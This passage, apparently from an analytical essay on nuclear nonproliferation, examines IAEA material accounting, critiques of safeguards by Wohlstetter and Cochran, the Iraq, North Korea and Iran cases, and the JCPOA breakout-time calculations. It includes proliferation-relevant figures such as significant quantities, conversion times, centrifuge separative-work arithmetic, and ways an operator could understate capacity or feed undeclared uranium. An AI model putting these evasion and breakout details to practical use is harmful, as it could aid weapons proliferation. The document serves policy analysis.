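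| Entry | Uranium | Enrichment | Uranium-235 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening inventory (PB) | 2,000 kg | 5% | 100 kg |
| Received (X) | 500 kg | 5% | 25 kg |
| Tails shipped (Y) | 1,000 kg | 2% | 20 kg |
| **Expected from the books** | **1,500 kg** | | **105 kg** |
| Remaining feed | 760 kg | 5% | 38 kg |
| Enriched product | 90 kg | 60% | 54 kg |
| Remaining tails | 650 kg | 2% | 13 kg |
| **Closing inventory (PE)** | **1,500 kg** | | **105 kg** |
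| **Material unaccounted for** | **0 kg** | | **0 kg** |

The amounts balance for both total uranium and uranium-235. Real measurements would probably differ by a few hundred grams, because the plant handled 125 kg of uranium-235 and a 0.2 percent standard error on that amount is 0.25 kg.

MUF would also have been zero if the operator had never switched on the centrifuges. The plant would then hold 2,500 kg of uranium at 5 percent, containing 125 kg of uranium-235. Enrichment moves uranium-235 between cylinders inside the plant, and the equation includes only what enters, leaves and remains.

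The state is now much closer to weapons-grade uranium, however. The 60 percent product contains just over two significant quantities by the IAEA's count. The plant performed about 1,560 SWU during the year, and at that rate it would need about two weeks to turn part of this product into one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. Because the product is highly enriched, the IAEA would apply its one-month goal to it and send inspectors more often. If the state let them in and its declarations were complete, they would again find no diversion.

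Now suppose 15 kg of the 60 percent uranium is missing. MUF rises to 9 kg of uranium-235, which is about a third of a significant quantity and 36 times the standard error. Inspectors would demand an explanation, and if the state could not provide one, the Board could report it to the Security Council. The state could have kept all 54 kg in the plant and doubled the amount the following year without giving the Board any grounds to act under paragraph 19.

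## 1974–2006: The first critics, Iraq, North Korea and stronger inspections

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and called the test peaceful. Canada had supplied the research reactor that produced the plutonium, and the United States had supplied the heavy water the reactor needed. India had promised both countries to use their help only for peaceful purposes. But it had not joined the NPT, and the IAEA later pointed out that none of the material in the device was under its safeguards.

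So the test was not a failure of IAEA inspection, but it showed how far a civilian programme could take a state before anyone had to decide to build a bomb. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of intelligence failures, found that India decided to produce and separate plutonium in 1956, long before it decided to make an explosive. India had separated some by 1965, years before it had a working power reactor. A summary of her study appears in Zarate and Sokolski's *Nuclear Heuristics* (2009), a collection of writings by her and her husband Albert, a nuclear strategist.

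### Wohlstetter's case against inspection without limits

In his 1976 essay "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules", Albert Wohlstetter argued that NPT members could legally do much of what India had done. He warned that over the next ten years or so, many countries that had promised not to make bombs could "come within hours of a bomb without plainly violating their agreement". They would not have to divert anything, so inspectors looking for diversion would find nothing.

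His first premise was that fissile material is the hardest part of a bomb to get. A government can design a weapon and test its conventional explosives while its civilian programme accumulates plutonium, so that little remains to be done once the material is available. Some of this design and testing would break Article II on the American reading of 1968, but IAEA inspectors were not looking for it.

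How much more a state must do to make a bomb depends on the form of its nuclear material. Plutonium in spent fuel is mixed with intensely radioactive waste, and Wohlstetter estimated that a plant to extract it would cost $75–100 million. Many governments then planned to recycle the extracted plutonium as mixed-oxide fuel, a blend of plutonium and uranium oxides. Fresh mixed-oxide fuel is much easier to handle, and a laboratory costing about $235,000 could recover 5 kg of plutonium from it every day. A state that already had separated plutonium oxide could turn it into metal within a week.

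The nuclear industry's usual answer was that plutonium from power reactors makes poor bombs. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more plutonium-240 it builds up, and plutonium-240 emits stray neutrons that can start the chain reaction too early. Wohlstetter replied with a declassified memorandum from July 1945, in which Oppenheimer estimated that the Nagasaki bomb had a 12 percent chance of falling short of its best yield, but only about a 2 percent chance of yielding less than a kiloton (the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). More plutonium-240 makes an early explosion more likely, but the minimum yield stays at around a kiloton. A 1-kiloton bomb would still destroy a quarter of the area that an 8-kiloton bomb would, since the area of blast damage grows with the two-thirds power of the yield.

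Wohlstetter also pointed out that a government does not need a secret plan. It can build a reprocessing plant for its electricity programme, in good faith or not, and decide about weapons later. By then it has already paid most of the cost and has avoided the political trouble that an open weapons programme would cause.

The most important premise concerned time. The IAEA has no police force, so the most that inspection can offer is a warning, and a warning is useful only if other governments can still do something about it. The condition can be written as an inequality:

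time to detect + time to respond < time left to finish the bomb

The IAEA's own planning figures fail this test for pure compounds of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, because its one-month detection goal is longer than the conversion time. Even if inspectors detected a diversion instantly, governments would have only one to three weeks to respond. Wohlstetter concluded that nobody can effectively safeguard material that is days or hours from a bomb, however good the inspectors are.

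He compared such a state with the United States in the spring of 1947, which stored its plutonium bombs in pieces. Even a skilled team would have needed several days to assemble one, and the United States had no such team at the time. The world still regarded it as the nuclear power. In a 1979 report, the Wohlstetters and Gregory Jones took the comparison further. They argued that if a government is losing a short war and can assemble a bomb before the war ends, then for its enemy it already has nuclear weapons, whatever its legal status.

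Diplomacy is slow, and even instant detection might not leave enough time for it if a state were already close to a bomb, so Wohlstetter wanted to keep states further away. He proposed that suppliers refuse to export enrichment and reprocessing plants, lease low-enriched fuel to other countries, and take back the spent fuel. He also wanted the United States to set an example by delaying its own plutonium separation for at least five or ten years. He thought this delay would cost very little, because even free reprocessing would change the price of nuclear electricity by only 1 or 2 percent. He supported better IAEA inspection, but said it would help only if agreements made it a violation to accumulate material usable in bombs, "whether accounted for or not".

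Wohlstetter's argument is strong on what inspection can do and weaker on how likely states are to build a bomb once they are close to one. He knew this, and noted that experts had wrongly predicted a rapid spread of nuclear weapons since 1945. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow said that a dozen or more states could have the bomb within about six years, but only three more countries tested one in the 22 years after Britain did. Political will mattered more than technical ability, and alliances had weakened the demand for weapons. Wohlstetter claimed that a state close to a bomb needs a much smaller push to finish it.

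### Cochran's version, with centrifuges

In *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the physicist Thomas Cochran (2005) reconstructed the shipments of uranium from Oak Ridge to Los Alamos in July 1945 and found that the laboratory must have made the last parts for the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. The IAEA's estimate that turning uranium metal into bomb parts takes 7 to 10 days is therefore reasonable, but Cochran found it puzzling that the detection goal was a month. He added that both periods were too short for IAEA staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the Security Council, and that diplomatic pressure would take longer.

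Cochran also thought the significant quantities were too large by a factor of about eight. This is right for a skilled designer who wants a small explosion. His organisation, the Natural Resources Defense Council, estimated that such a designer could get 1 kiloton from 1 kg of plutonium or 2.5 kg of highly enriched uranium. A beginner who wants 20 kilotons, however, would need about 6 kg of plutonium or 16 kg of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA's figures of 8 kg and 25 kg include manufacturing losses, so they are not far off for a first bomb of that size.

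Wohlstetter had worried mainly about plutonium, because an enrichment plant in 1976 cost billions of dollars and took years to build. Most large plants then used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous barriers. By 2005 centrifuges had made enrichment a greater concern. Cochran quoted Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who said that a diffusion plant holds so much gas that it takes months to reach full production after a change, whereas a centrifuge plant takes hours. A government could therefore seize its own inspected centrifuge plant, reconfigure it and start making weapons-grade uranium almost at once.

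Centrifuge plants are also easy to hide. Miller estimated that one able to make 25 kg of 90 percent enriched uranium a year would cover about 500 square metres and use less than 100 kilowatts of power. Even at a declared plant, inspectors could not verify how much separative work the plant could do, so an operator could understate its capacity, feed in undeclared uranium between visits, and build up an extra stock of low-enriched uranium for a hidden plant.

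Measurement errors grow with the size of a reprocessing plant. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities?*, calculated the smallest loss that accounting could reliably detect at a plant handling 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. With a 1 percent measurement uncertainty, that loss was 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. They reported that the IAEA had responded to such figures by adopting a looser detection standard that its instruments could meet. Seals and cameras help, but they cannot cover all of a plant's pipes, valves and tanks.

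### The IAEA's answer

The IAEA published its 1983 booklet partly in response to a decade of criticism. Its main point was that safeguards were one measure among several. Governments could also restrict exports, bind themselves by treaty, and reduce the insecurity that makes states want nuclear weapons. The IAEA considered reducing insecurity the most important of these, because the decision to build a bomb is political.

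The agency also had a practical objection to denying states the technology. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had tried secrecy until the mid-1950s, but it had not stopped new weapon programmes. They kept enrichment secret even after they published most other nuclear technology in 1955, yet ten or more countries had mastered it by 1983. Probably 20 to 25 could reprocess spent fuel. Stricter embargoes might even lead some states to build their own uninspected plants.

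The booklet acknowledged that inspectors had no right to search a country for undeclared plants and that the IAEA could not compel a state to obey its Board. It added that penalties would depend on other governments' decisions, and that past collective sanctions, such as those against Italy in the 1930s and Southern Rhodesia in the 1960s, had not been very effective. Money was also short, and in 1981 inspectors carried out only about 54 percent of the routine inspection work agreed for the plants they covered.

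The IAEA argued that a state would gain little from a sudden diversion. Inspectors would discover it at the next inventory, if not before, and a state that wanted weapons could instead leave the NPT on three months' notice and keep its material. This is a fair defence of the inspectors, but it concedes most of Wohlstetter's case. He had argued that a state could prepare for a bomb without diverting anything, not that inspectors would miss diversions. The lawful withdrawal the IAEA described was one way such a state could go on to build the bomb.

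The two sides were closer on what to do about fuel plants. The IAEA agreed that more national enrichment and reprocessing plants would give more countries direct access to weapons-usable material. It hoped that reliable supplies of fuel would persuade states not to build such plants, while Wohlstetter wanted the rules to discourage states from building them.

### The search for a technical fix, and the turn to export controls

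Some fuel cycles pass through weapons-usable material, but engineers might be able to design one that does not. In 1977, on American initiative, governments began a joint study of this possibility, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation. Many nuclear programmes at the time assumed that breeder reactors would eventually replace ordinary ones and would need plutonium on a large scale. President Carter wanted to delay the commitment to breeders and plutonium.

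The study ended in March 1980. According to the IAEA's summary, it concluded that there was no easy technical way to stop a state from acquiring nuclear explosive material, and that fuel cycles could not be ranked by their proliferation risk. The answer had to come from politics, new institutions and better safeguards. The refusal to rank fuel cycles is hard to reconcile with Wohlstetter's figures, since a country that uses low-enriched fuel and sends the spent fuel abroad is plainly further from a bomb than one with a store of separated plutonium. But a ranking would have singled out the breeder programmes of several participants.

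Supplier states had already started to act on their own. After India's test, they met in London and agreed on extra conditions for nuclear exports, known as the London Guidelines. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 went further by restricting exports of reprocessing and other sensitive technology and requiring the US government to renegotiate many of its existing supply agreements. The United States, Canada, Australia and some European countries began to require customers to accept inspection of all their nuclear activities, though other exporters asked only for inspection of what they sold.

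These controls limited latency directly, because a country without a reprocessing plant cannot separate plutonium. They worked best on allies that depended on the supplier. American pressure helped stop French sales of reprocessing plants to South Korea and Taiwan. The United States had less success against West Germany's sale of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil. By the time France withdrew from a reprocessing contract with Pakistan, Pakistan was already working on centrifuges, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the Netherlands.

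Customers complained that suppliers were changing the terms of the NPT on their own. At a conference in Persepolis, Iran, in 1977, many delegates argued that the "inalienable right" in Article IV included the right to stock plutonium. The Wohlstetters and Jones replied that Article IV applies only in conformity with the treaty's ban on helping others to make weapons. They thought it absurd to read the treaty as an exchange in which one side hands over material that could be made into a bomb within days and the other gives a promise it can revoke. Neither side persuaded the other, and each supplier continued to set its own export policy. Export controls did not reach a state that made its own equipment or bought it secretly.

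### Iraq's hidden programme

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed a research reactor near Baghdad. Iraq belonged to the NPT, and two years later the IAEA stated in its booklet that Iraq had been abiding by its safeguards obligations. The IAEA wrote that the planned inspections would have been "more than adequate" to detect an attempted diversion. It also expected national intelligence services to notice if a state built a significant secret plant.

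After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave the IAEA wide powers to search Iraq. Inspectors found undeclared nuclear material, several efforts to enrich uranium, reprocessing experiments and work on a weapon design. Some of this work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a research centre that IAEA inspectors had been visiting regularly. Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea (2020), in *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism*, explain that the agency had no procedures for finding a programme with no obvious links to declared plants. In principle it could have demanded a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it did not know which sites to inspect.

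Until then the IAEA had mostly checked whether a state's declarations were correct, meaning that the material on the books was really in the plant. Iraq showed that the declarations also had to be complete, because an accurate account of declared uranium is of little use if there is more uranium somewhere else. In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could carry out special inspections wherever it had reason to suspect undeclared nuclear activity. The following year the agency began a reform called Programme 93+2, which it planned to finish in two years, in time for the 1995 NPT conference.

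### What the reforms added

The IAEA could introduce the first set of measures under its existing agreements. States had to supply the designs of new plants much earlier, so inspectors could begin checking a plant before construction started. Analysts made more use of trade records, satellite images and other outside information. Inspectors also made some visits without notice.

The most powerful new technique was environmental sampling. An inspector wipes surfaces in a plant with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in the microscopic particles that stick to it. Even the cleanest enrichment plants release a few particles. If a plant has declared only low-enriched uranium and the cloth carries highly enriched particles, the operator has to explain where they came from. Cochran quotes Miller as saying that sampling had dramatically improved the chance of catching secret high enrichment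 at a declared plant. Sampling does not reveal extra production at the declared enrichment level, because the particles look the same as those from declared production.

Other measures needed new legal authority because they would take the IAEA beyond declared nuclear sites. In 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state may choose to sign. A state with a protocol reports on its nuclear research, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and export of specialised equipment such as centrifuge parts. Inspectors can visit these places, usually at a day's notice, to resolve questions about undeclared work. *The Verification Challenge* (Shea, 2015) describes the agency's move from checking states' accounts to a more forensic approach. Analysts consider every step a state would have to take towards a weapon and look for signs of each one.

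With this information the IAEA can draw the broader conclusion that *all* nuclear material in a state remained in peaceful activities. It must find that nobody diverted declared material and that there is no sign of undeclared material or activities. Without a protocol, it can draw a conclusion only about the declared material. In 2024 the IAEA applied comprehensive safeguards agreements in 182 states. Of these, 137 also had an Additional Protocol in force, and 75 received the broader conclusion. One more state with a comprehensive agreement had brought a protocol into force by June 2025, according to the IAEA.

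These were large improvements, and they dealt with the failure that Iraq had exposed. But the new powers are all for finding hidden programmes, as governments had asked the IAEA to do, and none of them reduces what a state may do in the open.

| Measure | What inspectors can find | What a state may still do |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier design information | A planned enrichment plant, before construction | Build it |
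| Environmental sampling | Enrichment above the declared level | Declare a higher level and enrich to it |
| Additional Protocol | Undeclared sites, and gaps in reports of equipment manufacture | Make centrifuges and report them |
| Broader conclusion | No sign of diversion or undeclared material | Keep any amount of declared enriched uranium or plutonium |

Japan, for example, has received the broader conclusion for many years while owning tonnes of separated plutonium.

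The reforms even loosened some inspections. Once a state has the broader conclusion, the IAEA can visit its declared plants less often and accept longer detection times. The IAEA reasons that diverted material would still need processing, and it is now confident that the state has no secret plant to do it in. Kuperman and colleagues doubt this reasoning, because it holds only if the IAEA can find every hidden plant and the state cannot send the material to another country. The change makes sense as a way to spend a limited budget where cheating is most likely. It is less reassuring for a state with a clean record and a large stock of material, which could break out at the declared plants that inspectors now visit less often.

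### North Korea: an early warning that did not prevent a bomb

North Korea was the first test of the IAEA's new determination. It had joined the NPT in 1985 but did not bring its safeguards agreement into force until April 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single experiment. But laboratories found that the isotopes in the inspectors' samples indicated several rounds of reprocessing over several years, and therefore plutonium that North Korea had not declared.

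The IAEA asked to see two sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste and might have shown how much plutonium North Korea had. North Korea refused. In February 1993 the agency formally demanded a special inspection, and North Korea refused again. The agency's Board then found it in non-compliance, according to Carlson and colleagues. The inspectors had succeeded at detection, catching a false declaration about a small amount of material within a year of their first visit.

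The response was slower. North Korea announced in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT. In May, three months after the demand for a special inspection, the Security Council passed a resolution that urged the North to reconsider and admit the inspectors, but imposed no penalty. In those three months, a prepared state with separated plutonium could have made the metal parts for a bomb several times over.

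North Korea suspended its withdrawal in June, one day before it would have taken effect. In a deal with the United States in October 1994, it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed to watch the closed plants and about 8,000 spent fuel rods. The freeze held for eight years and kept North Korea from separating the plutonium in those rods, which was enough for several bombs. It failed after American officials accused North Korea in October 2002 of running a secret enrichment programme. In December North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and cameras and expelled the inspectors.

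On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice in 1993. The IAEA's Board referred the matter to the Security Council in February, and the Council took no action for more than three years. North Korea reprocessed the fuel rods and tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

Nearly 14 years passed between the demand for a special inspection and the test, far more warning than Wohlstetter had asked for. Governments failed to use that time for reasons that had little to do with inspection. China was unwilling to support strong sanctions, and a military strike could have started a war within artillery range of Seoul. Wohlstetter's inequality is therefore a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because governments must also be willing to respond effectively.

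North Korea violated its obligations, so it is not an example of purely legal latency, but its fuel rods are still relevant to that problem. Inspectors knew where the rods were, had counted them and had watched them for years, but this made no difference once the government decided to send the inspectors home.

### "Virtual" weapon states and shared fuel plants

Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA from 1997 to 2009, came to a view close to Wohlstetter's. In *The Economist* in October 2003, he proposed that states separate plutonium and enrich uranium only in plants under multinational control. Three years later, a week after North Korea's test, he warned a safeguards conference in Vienna about "virtual" nuclear weapon states. These countries had mastered enrichment or reprocessing and so could make a weapon in a very short time, though they had not necessarily broken any rule. He thought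 there might be 20 or 30 of them.

The estimate came from ElBaradei, who headed the agency whose inspectors had spent ten years getting better at finding secret plants. He did not think better inspection could solve this part of the problem. If a state could lawfully own the whole fuel cycle, its neighbours would have to rely on its intentions, which could change much faster than the neighbours could respond.

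His remedy was old. International ownership had been central to the American plan of 1946. The IAEA studied regional fuel centres in 1977, and in 1983 it listed several related schemes, including an international fuel bank and international storage of plutonium. None had succeeded. Wohlstetter had supported multinational enrichment centres provided they supplied only low-enriched uranium. A centre that shipped plutonium fuel to its members would be giving them bomb material with international approval.

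Under shared ownership, staff from several countries would notice if the host began to change the plant, and a seizure would give the clear warning that the 1946 planners wanted. But the host would still have the centrifuges on its territory, and the partners might learn how to build their own. Khan got his designs while working for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, an enrichment company that the British, Dutch and West German governments had set up together.

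In February 2004, after ElBaradei's article, President George W. Bush called on suppliers to refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any state that did not already have a full-scale working plant. A year later, an expert group appointed by ElBaradei reported on milder options, from better supply guarantees to joint ownership of new and existing plants. ElBaradei also suggested a five-year pause in building new enrichment and reprocessing plants, but governments did not agree to it.

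States that enriched uranium, or thought they might want to, had several reasons to object. Bush's plan would have permanently divided the NPT's non-nuclear-weapon states into those that could enrich uranium and those that had to buy it enriched. Germany, the Netherlands and Japan already had plants and would have kept them. Brazil was about to open one, while Argentina, South Africa, Canada and Australia wanted to keep the option. Canada and Australia mine a lot of uranium and could earn more by selling it enriched. These governments saw Article IV as one of the benefits they had received for renouncing nuclear weapons, and they did not want to give up part of it for nothing.

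Commercial secrecy was another obstacle. In 2004 Brazil hid large parts of its Resende enrichment plant behind walls and coverings when IAEA inspectors came, saying it was protecting its technology. The two sides reached a compromise later that year. A government reluctant to show inspectors its centrifuges is unlikely to want foreign partners running them. Some governments may also have wanted to keep the option of building a weapon, though none would have given that as its reason.

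Buyers also had grounds to doubt that a foreign supplier would always deliver. In 1974 the United States, then the main source of enriched fuel outside the Soviet bloc, stopped taking new foreign orders because it had overestimated demand at home. Wohlstetter himself blamed that decision for other countries' rush to build their own plants. Iran bought a share in a multinational enrichment plant in France in the 1970s but never received any enriched uranium from it. A fuel bank was meant to remove the worry about supply, and the IAEA eventually opened one in Kazakhstan, but a state can use it without giving up enrichment.

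## 2003–2018: Iran's enrichment programme and the deal that limited it

Iran was one of the states that chose to make its own nuclear fuel, and it worked on this in secret for years. In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed that Iran was building undeclared nuclear sites, including one near Natanz. Kerr reports that the US government already knew of at least some of this work. When ElBaradei visited Natanz in February 2003, Iranian officials declared a pilot enrichment plant there for about 1,000 centrifuges and a commercial one for more than 50,000.

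Iran did not break the rules that then applied to it just by keeping quiet about a plant under construction. According to an IAEA report of June 2003, reprinted in the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2005), the old 180-day rule for declaring a new plant's design still applied. During the visit Iran agreed to report future plants as soon as it decided to build them. The IAEA did not list the building of Natanz among Iran's failures, which mostly involved small experiments elsewhere.

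### The non-compliance finding of 2005

In 1991 Iran imported about 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium compounds without telling the IAEA. Inspectors weighed the cylinders of uranium hexafluoride in 2003 and found one too light. Iranian officials first blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg, but later admitted that their engineers had used it to test centrifuges at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran.

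More admissions followed in October 2003. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), Iran had been developing centrifuges for 18 years and laser enrichment for 12. It had also irradiated 7 kg of uranium oxide and extracted a small amount of plutonium from part of it. The amounts were small, with the 1991 imports containing less than 10 kg of uranium-235, about an eighth of a significant quantity. The IAEA had so far found no evidence that the undeclared work was part of a weapons programme, but said that after so much concealment it would need time to rule this out.

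The Board waited almost two more years because Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran. In October 2003 Iran agreed to suspend enrichment, and in December it signed an Additional Protocol, which it applied without ratifying. The suspension was patchy until a more detailed agreement in November 2004. That month, AFP (2004) quoted an IAEA report's statement that all of Iran's declared material "has been accounted for". Iran resumed uranium conversion, the step before enrichment, in August 2005.

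On 24 September 2005 the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. The IAEA (2005) based the finding on Iran's failures to report nuclear material, its processing and where it was processed. Enrichment was not among the breaches. The Board urged Iran to suspend enrichment again, but its resolution described the earlier suspension as a "voluntary, non legally binding confidence building measure". In January, Jack Straw, the British Foreign Secretary, had likewise written that the NPT did not specifically prohibit enrichment and permitted it for exclusively peaceful purposes.

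The Board's second finding had more to do with latency. The Board said that Iran's concealment and the nature of its activities had left an "absence of confidence" in the programme's peaceful purpose, and that this raised questions for the Security Council.

### What the Security Council could order

The Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, after Iran said it would resume centrifuge research. On 31 July the Council adopted resolution 1696, which demanded that Iran suspend all enrichment and reprocessing, including research. The United Nations' *Security Council Demands Iran Suspend Uranium Enrichment by 31 August* (2006) records the vote as 14 to 1, with Qatar against.

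Iran's ambassador, Javad Zarif, argued that Article IV of the NPT recognised his country's right to enrich. He said Iran had voluntarily paused enrichment for two years and had now resumed it in plants under full safeguards. He called the Council's threshold for enrichment arbitrary, and pointed out that Iran was one of 46 countries where the IAEA had not yet ruled out undeclared activity, and that 14 of the others were European. In December, Iran's representative said inspectors had reported no evidence of diversion, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Sanctions on Iran for Failure to Halt Uranium Enrichment* (2006).

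In response, the Council's members relied on the UN Charter, which lets the Council decide what threatens international peace and obliges every UN member to carry out its decisions. They did not claim that the NPT banned enrichment, and Resolution 1696 recalled the right to peaceful nuclear energy. Reed (2006), in *UN Resolution 1696 Moots Iranian Legal Claims*, accepts Iran's claim that the IAEA had no power to require a suspension, but argues that the resolution made this irrelevant, because under Article 103 of the Charter a state's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaty obligations.

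Reed's conclusion is sound, although Iran could have obeyed without breaking any NPT obligation, since a right to enrich does not oblige a state to enrich. The Security Council had banned Iran from enriching because it judged Iran's programme dangerous, while other NPT members could go on enriching.

Iran did not comply. In December 2006 the Council ordered the suspension again and added sanctions, including a ban on selling Iran equipment for enrichment. By 2010 the Council had adopted six resolutions, four of which imposed restrictions. Adler reports in *Iran and the IAEA* that Iran had no centrifuges running in 2003 but 3,772 enriching uranium by August 2010, with another 5,084 installed.

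In September 2009 the United States and its allies revealed a second enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near the city of Qom. Iran said it had broken no rule, because in 2007 it had gone back to giving 180 days' notice. Kerr points out that Iran's safeguards agreement did not allow it to make that change alone. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in February 2010. The IAEA's legal complaint was that Iran had given inspectors too little notice to adjust their procedures, not that it had enriched to that level.

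### A deal that limited capability

Sanctions and a change of president brought Iran back to serious negotiations in 2013. Under an interim agreement that November, it stopped enriching above 5 percent and installed no more centrifuges. On 14 July 2015 Iran, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). Iran accepted limits on how much it could enrich, and the other governments lifted sanctions in return.

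| | Before the deal | Under the deal | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges | About 19,100 installed | 6,104 installed, of which 5,060 could enrich | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 20 percent until the interim agreement, then 5 percent | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Low-enriched uranium | About 10,000 kg | 300 kg, as uranium hexafluoride | 15 years |
| Fordow | 2,710 centrifuges installed | No uranium enrichment | 15 years |

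The centrifuge limit would therefore have ended around the end of 2025 and the others in early 2031. All 5,060 enriching machines had to be IR-1s, Iran's first and weakest model. Iran also disabled the core of its unfinished heavy-water reactor at Arak. The reactor's spent fuel would have contained plutonium well suited to weapons. Iran agreed to export spent fuel from all its reactors.

The deal also gave inspectors new rights. Iran applied the Additional Protocol again. The deal provided for the IAEA to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for 20 years and of uranium ore concentrate for 25. Shea, a former IAEA safeguards official, noted before the final deal that monitoring centrifuge manufacture went beyond the normal scope of safeguards. If Iran refused access to a suspected site, Iran and the IAEA had 14 days to settle the matter. If they failed, a commission of the deal's participants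 had seven days to decide what Iran should do, and Iran had three days to do it.

The JCPOA's limits were separate from Iran's safeguards agreement. If Iran had openly enriched uranium to 5 percent in 2016, it would have broken the JCPOA, but inspectors could still have concluded that it had diverted no nuclear material.

The negotiators also found a way around the Security Council veto that Baruch had tried to remove in 1946. A participant that believed Iran was seriously violating the deal could force a vote on whether to continue sanctions relief. Any permanent member could veto continued relief, and the old sanctions resolutions would then return, as they did in 2025.

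### How 12 months became 5,060 centrifuges

American officials estimated in 2015 that Iran's breakout time was two to three months. Their target was at least 12, to give governments time to respond if inspectors reported a breakout. Engineers could turn that target into limits with a simple relation:

Breakout time = separative work still needed ÷ (number of centrifuges × annual output of each)

Removing enriched uranium increases the enrichment work Iran would still need to do for a weapon, and removing centrifuges reduces the rate at which it can do that work. An IR-1 centrifuge performs roughly 0.9 separative work units (SWU) a year, so 5,060 of them provide about 4,550 SWU a year.

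The permitted 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride contains about 203 kg of uranium, of which only 7.4 kg is uranium-235 at 3.67 percent enrichment. Enriching all of it further would produce about 7 kg of weapons-grade uranium. Iran would have to make the other 21 kg of a significant quantity from natural uranium. Producing the full quantity would take about 4,420 SWU, or 11.7 months, by the separative work formula used earlier with final tails at 0.3 percent. Reconnecting the cascades would bring the total to about a year.

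In early 2015 Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for several bombs. Starting with 3.67 percent material and leaving natural uranium as tails, it would have needed about 1,460 SWU for the first bomb. With about 10,000 centrifuges enriching, this would have taken just under two months, again not counting preparation. The table shows the effect of leaving out one limit at a time from the deal.

| Limits | Work needed | Capacity per year | Breakout time |
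|---|---|---|---|
| None, as in early 2015 | 1,460 SWU | 9,000 SWU | 1.9 months |
| All | 4,420 SWU | 4,550 SWU | 11.7 months |
| No centrifuge limit, 10,000 running | 4,420 SWU | 9,000 SWU | 5.9 months |
| No centrifuge limit, 19,000 running | 4,420 SWU | 17,100 SWU | 3.1 months |
| No 300 kg limit | 1,460 SWU | 4,550 SWU | 3.9 months |
| No 3.67 percent limit, 300 kg held at 20 percent | 260 SWU | 4,550 SWU | 3 weeks |

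The cut in Iran's enriched uranium stock tripled the enrichment work needed, while the centrifuge limit only halved the capacity Iran was using in 2015. The stock cut therefore did more, unless Iran could have switched on its idle centrifuges quickly, in which case the centrifuge limit mattered slightly more.

Removing the enrichment cap would have weakened the deal the most, though. Without it, in about 20 months the 5,060 permitted centrifuges could have filled the 300 kg allowance with uranium enriched to 20 percent. Iran would then have been three weeks from a significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium. The cap was also one of the easier limits for Iran to accept, because Iran had already stopped enriching above 5 percent.

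The limits could be traded against each other. If Iran had insisted on a 1,000 kg stock of enriched uranium, it could have kept only about 2,500 IR-1 centrifuges for the same 12-month breakout time. The ban on enrichment at Fordow had a different purpose. Fordow is inside a mountain, which makes it harder to bomb, so ending enrichment there made a military response to a breakout more credible.

### Objections and replies

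The deal's most obvious weakness was that its limits expired. After ten years Iran could install more centrifuges, and 19,000 IR-1s would have cut breakout time to about three months even with the stock limits still in force. The stock limits would expire after 15 years. Shea listed the possibility that Iran would wait for the restrictions to lapse and then pursue a weapons capability.

Defenders replied that without the deal, Iran's breakout time would already have been two months in 2015. The Additional Protocol was meant to continue indefinitely, and Iran's promise under Article II had no expiry date. Shea added that detection methods and politics might improve in the meantime. These are good reasons to prefer the deal to no deal. But neither the Additional Protocol nor Article II limits enrichment, so the original problem would have returned by 2031 unless governments had negotiated a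 new agreement.

Critics also objected that the deal let Iran keep testing better centrifuges in small numbers, as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them. Better centrifuges would let Iran enrich faster once the deal's limits expired. The Iran Primer's *Timeline* reports that the IR-9, which Iran began testing in 2021, can enrich uranium 50 times faster than the IR-1. About 100 IR-9s would match the capacity the deal permitted. Supporters could answer that Iran would have done more research without a deal and that inspectors could count the rotors it made, but Iran's engineers would still keep what they learned.

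The 12-month breakout time was a calculation that nobody could test. The result is 15 months if an IR-1 produces 0.7 SWU a year and 10.5 months if it produces 1 SWU. The calculation also assumes that Iran would use only its declared plants. The comparison with 2015 is more reliable than either estimate, because the output of each IR-1 affects both estimates in the same way. Whatever that output is, the deal lengthened breakout time about sixfold. Inspectors counted centrifuges and weighed uranium, and did not have to verify the 12 months.

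A longer breakout time at Natanz would not help much if Iran enriched uranium somewhere else. Shea thought that if Iran decided to build weapons, it would most likely start with a secret programme, then rush to enrich the uranium at its declared plants if anyone discovered the secret one. He suggested that Iran might hide new facilities in cities, under hospitals or shopping malls, or on military bases. He also advised the IAEA to assume that Iran already knew how to build the rest of the weapon and lacked only the uranium.

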